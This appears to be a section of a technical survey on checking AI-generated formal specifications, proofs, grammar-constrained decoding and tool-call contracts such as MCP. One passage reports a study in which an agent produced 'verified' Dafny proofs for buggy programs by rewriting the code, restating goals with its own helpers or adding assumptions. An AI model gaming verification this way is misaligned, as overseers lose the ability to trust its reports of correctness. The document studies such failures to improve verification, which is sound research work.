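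OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. It judged whether a statement was faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Such a judge is useful for rejecting translations but much less useful for repairing them, because fixing every defect it reports would often leave another.

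The models also struggled to notice when a sentence was ambiguous. In a companion set of 146 statements, the experts withheld the surrounding text, which left 85 statements open to both faithful and unfaithful readings. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable, and usually picked one reading and gave a firm answer. When the experts supplied text that settled the meaning one way or the other, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases.

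### Measurements on programs

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what must be true of its output. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, a system that takes a task description and writes a specification, a program and a proof in Lean. The paper reports that LeetProof's specifications match the intent of the description in 97.4% of cases.

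The 97.4% figure comes from VERINA, a set of 189 programming problems with reference specifications, of which the researchers used 188. For 150 problems, or 80%, an AI prover proved that LeetProof's specification was equivalent to the reference. The researchers judged the other 38 by hand and accepted 33. In 16 of those 33 cases, they concluded that the reference was wrong, and VERINA's developers have since acknowledged and addressed 15 of these. The figure is therefore credible for tasks of this kind, but about a sixth of it depends on human judgement rather than proof.

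Other pipelines do far worse, though their headline figures may not show it. Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" percentage can hide three failures. The verifier may reject the proof, the proof may be unrelated to the specification, or the specification may not capture the requirement.

To measure how often a verifier accepts programs that don't formally specify what they should do, they reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at a set of Python exercises. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. For the others, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the program met the exercise's requirements.

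Vempaty and colleagues warn that the 1.9% figure does not show that the remaining postconditions are empty, since a postcondition can state the requirement without referring to a separate definition. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of accepted programs have no postcondition at all. Many of these programs probably lack one because the original pipeline's developers wrote the prompt around an example without a postcondition.

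Their own pipeline rejects programs whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark for the Rust language, and 229 of 1,545 failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. A more direct check turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it rejects wrong outputs. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 also passed a set of checks that included this one and a comparison of preconditions. Many working programs therefore had specifications that did not describe the task properly.

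Most benchmarks for verified code give the model a correct specification before it writes the program. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models without one on VeriCodeBench, which has 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote its own specification and then a program to meet it. Verifiers accepted 71% of the programs, but only about 44% of attempts produced both an accepted program and a specification that covered every item on a hand-written list of requirements. Nearly four in ten accepted programs had therefore met an incomplete specification.

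Repairing the programs improved acceptance much more than this combined score. When DeepSeek V3.2 received the verifier's error messages on the C tasks, its accepted programs rose from 34 to 60 out of 100. The number that also had complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11, because the repair step could not change the specification.

Fuller specifications can also make verification harder. Qian and colleagues asked models to list the individual constraints in a task before formalising them. For Kimi-K2.7-Code on Rust, this raised average coverage of requirements from 70% to 76%, but the number of accepted programs fell from 91 to 60. Judging by the acceptance rate alone would therefore favour less complete specifications.

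In other settings, the proof is a bigger obstacle than translating the intent. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gave models 303 C functions with their intended behaviour already described. The models preserved that behaviour in about 92% of preconditions and postconditions, but VeriFast, a verifier for C programs that manipulate memory, accepted 31.4% of the functions.

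An agent can go wrong in the most ways when it controls both the statement and the proof. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gave an agent 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones and asked it to produce a Dafny version of each that would verify. The agent succeeded for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. It had rewritten the code in 57% of the false proofs, restated the goal using its own helper functions in 35%, and added an assumption in 8%.

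Lahiri then required the agent to formalise the library functions and the precondition before it received the property to be proved, and used software to check that later steps did not change these formalisations. Under these rules, the system reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts (92%) were correct.

Most of the remaining errors concerned preconditions. One task was to compute 2ⁿ modulo p, but its description didn't specify that p must be positive, so the system refuted a correct program using a negative p. Another error involved a buggy program that was supposed to return the largest element of a list but returned that element plus 1. The agent copied the program's loop into its formal definition of Python's `max` function, so the specification contained the same bug and the proof succeeded.

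### Measurements in temporal logic

Requirements for controllers often concern order and time, and engineers commonly express them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For the lift, "whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually arrives" becomes G(call → F arrive). Moving the brackets gives (G call) → (F arrive), which requires the lift to arrive at least once only if someone holds the button down for ever, so a lift that ignored every ordinary call would satisfy it.

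A solver can check that an LTL formula is satisfiable (at least one execution meets it) and non-trivial (at least one execution violates it). The misbracketed formula passes both checks. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how common such errors are in a translator they trained on about 200,000 requirements from fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They report that 86% of its formulas for held-out requirements were satisfiable and non-trivial, although their breakdown of errors implies about 80%. Only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. With either figure, about two-thirds of the formulas that passed the checks differed in meaning from the reference.

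They examined 100 of these errors by hand. In 41 the scope was wrong, as in the lift example, and in 28 the model confused similar operators, such as "until" and a weaker form that allows the awaited event never to happen.

Current models may do better than 28%, because the translator is small and the general-purpose models in the comparison, which scored at most 15%, date from 2024. When Quansah and Bonnah trained the translator with a reward for passing the checks, the share of its translations equivalent to the reference rose from 18% to 28%. Passing the checks is evidence that a translation is sensible, but it does not show that the translation is correct.

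### What the remedies can establish

| Remedy | What it can prove | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation into English | Nothing | Whether the paraphrase matches the original |
| Property-based testing | That a specification fails on a particular case | Whether the expected answers are right, and what happens in untested cases |
| Redundant translations compared by a solver | That the translations agree or differ | Whether the shared reading is the intended one |
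| Matching a trusted library statement | That two formal statements are the same | Whether the trusted statement is right |
| Human review | Nothing | Everything the reviewer reads |

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into English so that a person or another model can compare it with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this on more than 2,000 statements, many with deliberate errors. With each method set to reject 3% of the faithful statements, back-translation caught 59% of the errors and a language model acting as judge caught 63%. Both did worst on errors in the types of objects, catching about 40%. A model may also recognise a famous theorem and describe that instead of the formula it was given. A paraphrase produced by fixed rules, such as "always, if call, then eventually, arrive", avoids this risk, provided that the wording preserves the grouping shown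 by the brackets.

Property-based testing automatically generates many cases and looks for one that breaks a stated property. LeetProof applies it to the specification before any program exists. One task is to decide whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list, as 3, 1, 2 is. A draft postcondition required only that the list have this property if the answer is "true", so a program that always answered "false" would have met the specification. Testing exposed the flaw with the list 1, 2, 3, for which the expected answer was "true" but the postcondition also allowed "false".

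Feng, Kurin and colleagues ran the same tests on other researchers' published reference specifications. They found 13 faulty entries in VERINA in nine minutes on a laptop, and later found three more with the help of an AI prover. They also found 18 problems among the 161 entries of CLEVER, a similar benchmark. About a tenth of the entries in the two benchmarks were defective.

A failed test proves that a specification is wrong, provided the expected answer is right, but a wrong specification can still pass every test. In LeetProof, the same model writes the specification and the test cases, and three wrong specifications survived because the tests happened to satisfy them. The search for other answers that the specification accepts assumes that the task has only one correct answer.

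Redundant translation means translating the same text several times and using a solver to check whether the results are logically equivalent. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of its Bedrock service for running language models, use this method when checking chatbot answers against company policies. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon described the approach in 2025. A language model first turns a policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. The system then translates each chatbot answer into logic several times. If the translations agree, the solver checks the result against the rules. If they don't, the system can report an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

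Suppose the chatbot says, "You can return the shoes unless they were on sale." One translation might say only that shoes not on sale can be returned, while another adds that sale shoes cannot. The solver proves that the translations differ by finding a case that only the first allows, in which a customer returns sale shoes.

Agreement among translations is weaker evidence that they are correct than disagreement is that at least one is wrong. If the shop counts 30 days from delivery and every translation counts from purchase, the solver will prove them all equivalent and all of them will be wrong. The Amazon researchers report "soundness" above 99% in their tests, meaning the system almost never approved an invalid statement. This is a measured rate, not logical soundness, so it could be lower for a policy with unusual wording.

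A solver can also check a translation by trying to prove it equivalent to a statement that people already trust. However, any two provable statements imply each other, so a wrong translation can pass. The swapped and real versions of the extreme-value theorem are both provable, for example, so a sufficiently strong prover would find them equivalent. Comparator's check on the Fermat proof was safer because it required an exact match.

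The method that Mohammad and Sheikh propose has the same problem. It compares the statements that a translation implies or follows from with those that the original sentence should imply or follow from. They report that it catches 90% of errors. It can expose a false translation, such as the version without "non-empty", but it could catch a true but irrelevant one only because the prover, limited to 30 seconds per query, fails to find proofs that exist.

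Equivalence is more informative for program specifications and LTL formulas, because the solver checks whether two formulas allow the same outputs or executions. But this check needs a trusted statement to compare against, and a new requirement rarely has one.

People have to settle whatever the tools leave open, and experts miss errors too. Feng, Mao and colleagues describe an exercise from a linear algebra textbook whose opening pages explain that **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The formal version in ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, covered only the complex numbers. Another group of experts later found and corrected the mistake.

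Review is also slow. The FaithAlign annotations took about eight person-months, or two to three hours per statement, though this included linking every phrase. Reviewers can save time by checking concrete cases instead of formulas. For example, a shop manager who cannot read logic can still say whether a customer should get a refund on day 40.

Someone checking that a formal specification matches its intended meaning has to read the specification and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore quick to review, even though its proof is long. A refund policy can take longer to review because someone has to check every rule in it, even though the proof for each answer may be short.

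## Restricting a language model's output to a grammar

A solver accepts only well-formed formulas, so one missing bracket makes even a faithful translation unusable. In a system that pairs a proposer with a checker, the proposer would finish the formula and try again after the checker rejects it as malformed. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents the error during generation by blocking every symbol that would make a well-formed output impossible. Developers use it to generate formulas, programs, database queries and JSON (a common text format for structured data), and to ensure that a model's requests to other software follow the agreed format.

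### From a prefix to a mask

A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as `12` or `true`. The tokens written so far form the prefix. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to an end-of-stream symbol that stops the output. The decoder, the program that runs the model, then uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

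Grammar-constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged and intervenes just before this choice. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate it with a grammar for sums such as `1+2` and `(1+2)+3`. Each step works as follows:

1. The decoder joins the tokens of the prefix into one string of characters.
2. A lexer groups the characters into terminals, the units that the grammar's rules refer to. Any run of digits, for example, is the terminal "number".
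3. A parser reads the terminals and works out which ones may come next. It keeps a stack to remember which brackets are still open.
4. For each token in the vocabulary, a checker determines whether the prefix plus that token could still grow into a valid string.
5. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, which is called renormalisation.

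After `1`, the grammar allows the token `+`, because `1+2` is a valid sum, but not `)`, because no bracket is open. After `(1`, it allows both. Suppose that after `1` the model gives `)` a probability of 0.5, `+` 0.3 and the end-of-stream symbol 0.2. Masking removes `)`, and renormalisation raises `+` to 0.6 and the end-of-stream symbol to 0.4.

A prefix is viable if adding more tokens can turn it into a valid string. A mask is sound if, after a viable prefix, it allows only tokens that keep the prefix viable, and complete if it allows all such tokens. An unsound mask can lead the model into a dead end, while an incomplete one blocks valid outputs.

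The prefix starts viable, and a sound mask keeps it viable at every step. If the decoder also allows the end-of-stream symbol only after a complete valid string, every output that ends is valid. This guarantee does not depend on the network, just as a proof checker's guarantee does not.

### Why tokens and terminals do not line up

The checker in step 4 is complicated because a token does not always correspond to one terminal. A model's developers choose its tokens to compress ordinary text, without regard to any grammar. In JSON, a single token may contain a whole terminal such as `true`, part of one such as `tru`, or several such as `}]`. The lexer also has to look ahead, because after `1` it cannot report a finished number when the next token may be another digit.

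If the checker ran the lexer and parser from scratch for each of tens of thousands of tokens, every step would take seconds instead of milliseconds. Practical tools therefore do most of the computation before generation starts, but their shortcuts have often been wrong. Bhat and colleagues report that Kanghee Park and colleagues tested several tools in 2025 and found that some produced strings outside the grammar, some masked valid tokens, and some never finished preprocessing even for simple grammars.

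Park and colleagues proposed a more modular algorithm, GreatGramma. Before generation, it computes which terminals each token would complete from each lexer state, and which terminal could come next. In the grammar for sums, the token `+` after an unfinished number completes "number" and starts "plus". GreatGramma then sorts the resulting sequences of terminals into three groups. When the parser expects a value, it can always accept "number, plus" and can never accept "number, number". Whether it can accept "number, closing bracket" depends on the stack, so the checker only tests sequences in this third group during generation.

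### The machine-checked proof of GreatGramma

In a paper accepted in November 2026, Bhat and colleagues proved in Lean that a GreatGramma checker is both sound and complete. They believe it is the first machine-checked proof to cover a whole algorithm of this kind. Write L for the set of valid strings, w for a viable prefix and v for a candidate token. The theorem has two parts:

- The checker allows v exactly when there are further tokens u such that the text of w, v and u together is in L.
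- The checker allows the end-of-stream symbol exactly when the text of w is already in L.

Trying to prove this exposed a bug in the published algorithm. Suppose a terminal is any number of `ab` pairs followed by a final `a`, so `a`, `aba` and `ababa` are all complete. After `ab`, the lexer is back in its starting state even though it is in the middle of a terminal. To allow empty output, the published version let the output end whenever the lexer was in that state, so it would also have let the output end at `ab`. The repaired version has a separate starting state that the lexer does not return to in the middle of a terminal.

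The theorem also depends on assumptions that the original paper left implicit. Most are easy to meet: no terminal is empty, every single character is also a token, and the lexer and parser can finish from every state. The hardest to meet is that the grammar must have a separator, such as a space or newline, that always ends the terminal before it and that the parser ignores. The proof uses this separator to show that the lexer allows any terminal to follow any other, which is why a finite table is enough.

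In JSON, a newline can serve as the separator. Python and the configuration format YAML may break the condition because their indentation carries meaning. If they do, the theorem does not apply to them, although a mask for Python could still be correct for other reasons.

The theorem takes the lexer and parser as given, so if an engineer encodes the wrong grammar, the mask is sound and complete for that grammar rather than the intended one. The verified checker contains a search whose running time can grow exponentially, because its developers preferred a clear proof to speed. A faster replacement would need its own proof. The developers also proved that the theorem's assumptions hold for a simplified version of JSON. That proof also relies on Lean's compiler, whereas the proof of the general theorem does not.

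### Valid prefixes that never end

A viable prefix has a valid completion, but the model may never write it. JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, so `[`, `[[` and `[[[` are all viable. Even a perfect mask would let a model keep opening brackets forever. In practice, the decoder stops at a token limit and returns truncated, invalid JSON.

Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, remedy this by estimating the fewest tokens needed to complete each prefix validly, based on how many tokens it takes to write each terminal. After `[[[`, for example, three closing brackets are missing, which takes three tokens unless the vocabulary has a token for several brackets at once. The decoder discards any token that would leave too little room to finish. They prove that if the estimate at the start is within the token limit, the decoder returns at least one valid output.

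The method limits how deeply brackets may nest in its calculations and explores only some of the possible outputs, so it may miss better ones. A tight length limit can also force the output to end early. If the user asks for ten cities and there is room for only four, the decoder may return a valid list of four.

### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking also changes which valid string the model writes. Suppose a grammar allows only two strings, one beginning with A and one with B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, but it gives the valid ending a probability of only 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

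Both first tokens are viable, so a decoder that samples from the masked probabilities picks A 90% of the time. The grammar then allows only one ending, and renormalisation raises its probability from 0.01 to 1, so the decoder returns the A string 90% of the time.

Without a mask, the model would write the A string with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the B string with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rest of its outputs would be invalid. Among the valid outputs, the A string would make up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%.

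| | Probability of first token | Probability of valid ending | Share under masking | Share among the model's own valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% |
| B string | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 91% |

In general, let p(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the valid string x. Conditioning on validity, which means keeping only the valid outputs, gives x the probability

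p(x) / P(valid),

where P(valid) is the chance that the model writes any valid string. Masking gives it the probability

p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step i. Conditioning divides every string by the same number, so it preserves their relative probabilities. Masking divides each string by a different product, which is smallest where the mask had to overrule the model most. In the example, it divides the A string by 0.01 and the B string by 0.9.

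A small Z often indicates that the model was writing something else. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked a model to rewrite a short program and restricted its output to the grammar of a simple programming language. The model began, "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". This English sentence was a valid program because, in that language, a name followed by other names is a function call.

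*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of grammatical output that means the opposite of what it should. A model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. Of the unlikely words that remain, "real" is slightly more probable than "major", so the decoder selects "real" and produces "real disaster" instead of the correct "major success". Both phrases satisfy the grammar, so the guarantee holds in either case.

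### Attempts to correct the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which runs the model without constraints until it produces a valid output. This reproduces the conditional distribution exactly, but in the example above it would discard about 90% of the attempts.

A decoder could avoid this waste by multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model's own continuation will be valid. For the first token, this gives 0.009 for A and 0.09 for B, which are in the right proportion. Computing that chance exactly is usually impossible because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

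Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates the probability that the model will complete a partial output grammatically. It records the dead ends it meets while sampling and lowers the probability of the tokens that led to them. The estimates improve with each sample, but the algorithm may need many samples.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small predictor in advance. Its method, SHIM, labels 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar as valid or invalid. The predictor learns from these to estimate the chance of a valid ending, given the lexer's state, the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM changes only the probabilities of tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is always grammatical.

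Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured each method's distance from the conditional distribution by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The average was about 0.16 for plain masking and 0.04 for the simpler version of SHIM, which took no longer to run than masking. ASAp averaged 0.35 and took more than five times as long, although they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, before it could converge. SHIM came closer than masking on three of four database queries and did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables.

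These results show that SHIM preserves the model's preferences better, but not that it produces better answers. A comparison by Tuccio and colleagues suggests that preserving preferences better does not always improve the answers. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generate ten candidates for each input and selected one by how well the model could reconstruct the input from it. They then repeated the selection with a correction for the bias of masking. The correction raised the score from 0.430 to 0.442 for classifying scientific abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 for finding names in text. It lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.302 for translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language.

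Tuccio and colleagues' method, GrammarRL, changes the model itself. During training, the model generates several outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the model scores them in two ways, neither of which requires examples of correct answers. One score measures how probable the output is given the input. The other measures how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises vague answers.

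Across the same three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, GrammarRL scored an average of 9.8 points out of 100 higher than ordinary masking that picks the most probable allowed token at each step. The largest gain was 22.8 points, for translation into glosses with the smallest model. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable one, provides much of the benefit without training. It beat GrammarRL at finding names with all three models, but takes about three times as much computation as ordinary masking. GrammarRL requires retraining the model for every new grammar.

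### Types and program equivalence

Grammars of this kind cannot rule out a program that uses an undefined variable or adds a number to a list of names, because those errors depend on declarations elsewhere in the program. Type-constrained decoding extends the mask to block these errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a decoder for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. It reports that the decoder more than halved compilation errors and increased the share of programs that worked correctly.

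The decoder has to check programs before they are finished. As Nagy and colleagues point out, `1 + myString` may be an error in a finished program, but the model may continue it to `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. A mask based on running an ordinary type checker on every prefix would block this valid program.

ChopChop works with the set of all programs that a prefix could still become. The user supplies a grammar and a pruner, a function that removes rule-breaking programs from a set. ChopChop allows the prefix if any program is left. In one example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop blocks `+` as the next token because 2 would then be one of the numbers. It allows another `2`, since the model can still write `1+221`. There are infinitely many such sums, but they follow a repeating pattern, so a finite graph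 with loops can represent them all.

No pruner that works on these graphs can remove every ill-typed program without also removing some well-typed ones. ChopChop's pruner therefore keeps every well-typed program and some ill-typed ones. The resulting mask is complete but not sound, so the model can reach a dead end. ChopChop checks each finished program before returning it, so every program it returns is well-typed, but some attempts return nothing.

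Nagy and colleagues tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters at five levels of randomness. They used 72 TypeScript tasks and 10 tasks that asked for an equivalent version of a short program. Adding up the results gives these totals:

| Constraint | TypeScript programs that compiled, of 1,080 | Equivalent programs, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 781 (72%) | 26 (17%) |
| Grammar only | 651 (60%) | 39 (26%) |
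| ChopChop | 932 (86%) | 124 (83%) |
| Mündler and colleagues' decoder | 1,035 (96%) | Not tested |

On TypeScript, the grammar alone did worse than no constraint, because ChopChop's grammar covers only a small part of the language and so blocked many programs that would have compiled. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between three sets: the programs the model can produce, those the constraint allows and those that are valid. It measures alignment as the size of the overlap of all three divided by the size of their union. When the mismatch is large, a decoder may have to backtrack so often that it is little better than rejection sampling.

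Compiling is a weak specification, since a function that always returns 0 can meet it. The equivalence test specifies more, but only because the user already has a correct program to compare with. ChopChop recognises only equivalences that follow from the rewrite rules it was given, and a model that copied the original program unchanged would pass the test.

A mask can also block a consequence of an error that the model has already made. In one case, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to reduce it inside a loop. ChopChop would allow the declaration because it is legal, then block the later assignment. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts. The models may add comments or blank lines, or write nested arithmetic until time runs out.

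On TypeScript, the largest model needed 81 milliseconds per token without the checks, and the checks added another 107 to 173 milliseconds. All three models date from 2023. Current models make fewer type errors, so the same checks would probably prevent fewer failures.

In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) go further by restricting the programming language. They designed sLua, a simplified, strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, and used it to generate new rules for a video game while the game runs. They prove that, with further restrictions on the language and a carefully designed set of game functions, every generated script terminates and runs without errors. A script for a healing spell could still harm the player, because harming the player breaks no rule of the language.

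### Safety properties that need a solver

Some errors depend on the values that variables can take. Division by `num` in a C program is safe only if `num` cannot be zero at that point, which may depend on earlier tests and assignments. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a solver to check such conditions during generation. The system translates the unfinished program into logical constraints, with placeholders for the missing parts. The solver tries to determine whether any completion is free of the chosen errors. If none is, the system blocks the proposed token.

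AGDecode is provably sound and complete if the solver always answers correctly, but real solvers sometimes run out of time. When that happens in conservative mode, AGDecode blocks the token, which preserves soundness but may exclude safe programs. In speculative mode, it allows the token and relies on a later check of the whole prefix.

Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode on 77 C programming tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model, checking for division by zero, uninitialised variables and null pointers. Of 11,804 solver queries, 23% reached the five-second limit. When the solver confirmed that a prefix was safe, it typically took one to two seconds. Backtracking was not yet implemented, so if a later check failed, the system could not replace the token responsible. They report examples and timings, but not how many finished programs were safe.

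Many of the timeouts occurred partway through an expression. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, `i + 1` or any longer expression that starts with the letter i, and the solver has to check all of these possibilities. Once the statement is complete, only one expression remains and the check is much easier. Maghera and colleagues therefore conclude that checking at the end of each statement can be practical where checking every token is not.

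Late checks make dead ends more likely, and a single character can lead to one. In C, `*arr` reads the value that `arr` points to, which is unsafe if `arr` may be null. If the model has written `*` and the solver then blocks `arr`, the model needs another pointer that is safe to read, and there may be none. AGDecode also leaves out a full model of memory to reduce solving time, so it cannot guarantee memory safety for C programs in general.

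## Tool interfaces, message standards and contracts

A constrained decoder can ensure that a model's request to another program has the agreed format. The program may still interpret a value differently from how the model used it, or the request may arrive when the program should refuse it.

Software engineers have dealt with both problems since one team's code first called another's. Types restrict the kind of value a caller may pass. Contracts also specify when a caller may make the call and what the call must achieve. Designers of multi-agent systems went further and tried to standardise the meaning of whole messages.

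### Design by contract

Design by contract treats a call between two pieces of software like a commercial agreement. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, uses the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes the client nothing if the package is too heavy.

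In software, the client's duties become a precondition and the supplier's duties a postcondition. For a bank transfer, they might be:

- Precondition: 0 < amount ≤ balance
- Postcondition: new balance = old balance − amount

A contract violation also identifies the faulty component. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if the postcondition fails after a correct call, it is in the routine. A routine without a precondition has to accept every call. Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a caller that meets the stated precondition is entitled to the result. For example, if transfers work only on weekdays, the contract has to include that condition.

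Meyer also advised against testing the same condition on both sides, because redundant checks add complexity and so make software less reliable. The caller guarantees the precondition, and the routine does not test it again. This division works when the caller is a program whose author can read the contract and check each call against it. Nobody can inspect a language model that way, and finding the model at fault after a bad transfer does not recover the money. A conventional program therefore has to guarantee the precondition and make the calls itself, with the model only suggesting them.

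### A standard for what messages mean

In the 1990s, researchers wanted agents from different organisations to negotiate and cooperate. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, defined a common set of messages for this purpose. FIPA (2002) gives each type of message a formal model of when an agent may send it and what the agent intends it to achieve. When agent i uses `inform` to tell agent j that a statement p is true, the model is:

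- Feasibility precondition: Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)
- Rational effect: Bⱼp

Bᵢp means i believes p. The rest of the precondition means that i does not already believe that j has any knowledge of whether p is true. The sender intends the rational effect, that j comes to believe p, but whether it does depends on how far j trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

A message can also name an ontology, the vocabulary that its terms come from. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent asks for an offer to sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10. The message doesn't specify the currency or whether the price is per box, so both agents must get these details from the `fruit-market` ontology. An agent that does not recognise an ontology can reply `not-understood`, so the sender at least learns that they don't share it.

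The main objection to this standard is that nobody can check whether an agent complies with it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, points out that testing a message's format is trivial, but testing its semantics means showing that the sender believed p. He saw no accepted way to attribute such beliefs to programs. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. Asking a language model what it believes would not solve this problem, because its answer would also need to be verified.

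Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined by program states. A program knows p if p is true in every possible state of the system in which the program's own state is the same as it is now. A lift controller whose memory reads "still" knows that the cabin is still only if the cabin can never be moving while the memory reads "still". Engineers can prove this for a program they have modelled formally.

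A social semantics instead defines messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that offers plums at 9 euros a box commits its owner to that price, whatever the agent believes. Anyone with the records of messages and deliveries can check whether the owner kept the commitment.

### What the Model Context Protocol fixes

Most language-model agents now use function schemas. A schema names a tool, describes it in English, and lists its parameters and their types in a form that software can check. The model reads the schema and writes a call to the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how programs called servers offer such tools to clients, the applications that run the models.

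Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current rules, dated 28 July 2026. In a November post, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. The current rules divide up as follows:

| | Required | Recommended | Left to English descriptions or the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Every tool has a schema for its input, and the server validates all inputs | The client shows the arguments to the user before sending them | What each value means, including its units |
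| Results | Structured results match the output schema, if the tool has one | The client validates results before the model sees them | What the results mean, and their structure if there is no schema |
| Permission | The server controls access and limits the rate of calls | A person can refuse any call | When a call is appropriate |
| Effects | The client distrusts a server's annotations unless it trusts the server | | What the tool changes |

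According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the schemas may now use every keyword in the 2020 version of JSON Schema. For example, a schema can require a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, or make one field compulsory when another is present. But it checks only the values in the message, so it cannot compare an amount with a bank balance.

A tool definition has no other field for formal preconditions or postconditions. Any condition on the state of the world must therefore go either in the English description, which only the model will act on, or in the server's code, where it becomes one of Meyer's hidden clauses.

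Schema validation can miss a unit error when the unit is given only in a description. One weather tool in the specification's examples returns the text "72°F". Another returns the number 22.5, and only its description specifies Celsius. If the second tool returned the Fahrenheit value 72 by mistake, the result would still match its schema.

Annotations are the closest MCP comes to describing a tool's effects. For example, a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Clients must not trust annotations by default, because a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes hints like these, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. It also reports that only about 17% of users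 turn on GitHub's read-only mode, the nearest working example of a filter based on such properties.

The July version also removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. This makes large services easier to run, because an ordinary load balancer can now spread requests across machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To keep track of a basket, a shop's server now returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. The server stores the basket's contents, so the model cannot corrupt them by misremembering. But the model can still add an item to the wrong basket, and if both baskets belong to the same user, the call will pass every check on types and permissions.

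One way to prevent such mistakes is to have the client, rather than the model, supply the value. A draft extension for file transfers does this for the file argument. The model still chooses the tool and the destination folder, but it no longer has to copy the file's details correctly.

### A valid call for the wrong amount

Suppose a transfer tool takes a recipient, a number called `amount` and a currency code. A user asks an agent to send Ana $100, and the model calls the tool with an `amount` of 100 and the currency `USD`. The tool interprets `amount` as cents, so Ana receives $1.

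The call matches the schema, and a sound grammar mask would allow it. The contract for bank transfers does not catch the error either. If the account holds $120, or 12,000 cents, the precondition is true because 100 is less than 12,000. The postcondition is also true because the balance falls by exactly 100 cents. The tool then returns "100" and "USD", which looks like confirmation, and the model tells the user that it has sent $100.

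A balance check can catch the opposite mistake, but only if the balance happens to be too low. If the tool expects dollars and the model sends 10,000, meaning cents, the check blocks the transfer from an account with $120 but allows it from one with $20,000.

Showing the arguments to the user, as MCP recommends, might not expose the error either, because "100 USD" is what the user asked for. The confirmation would have to show how the tool interprets the call, which is "$1.00 to Ana".

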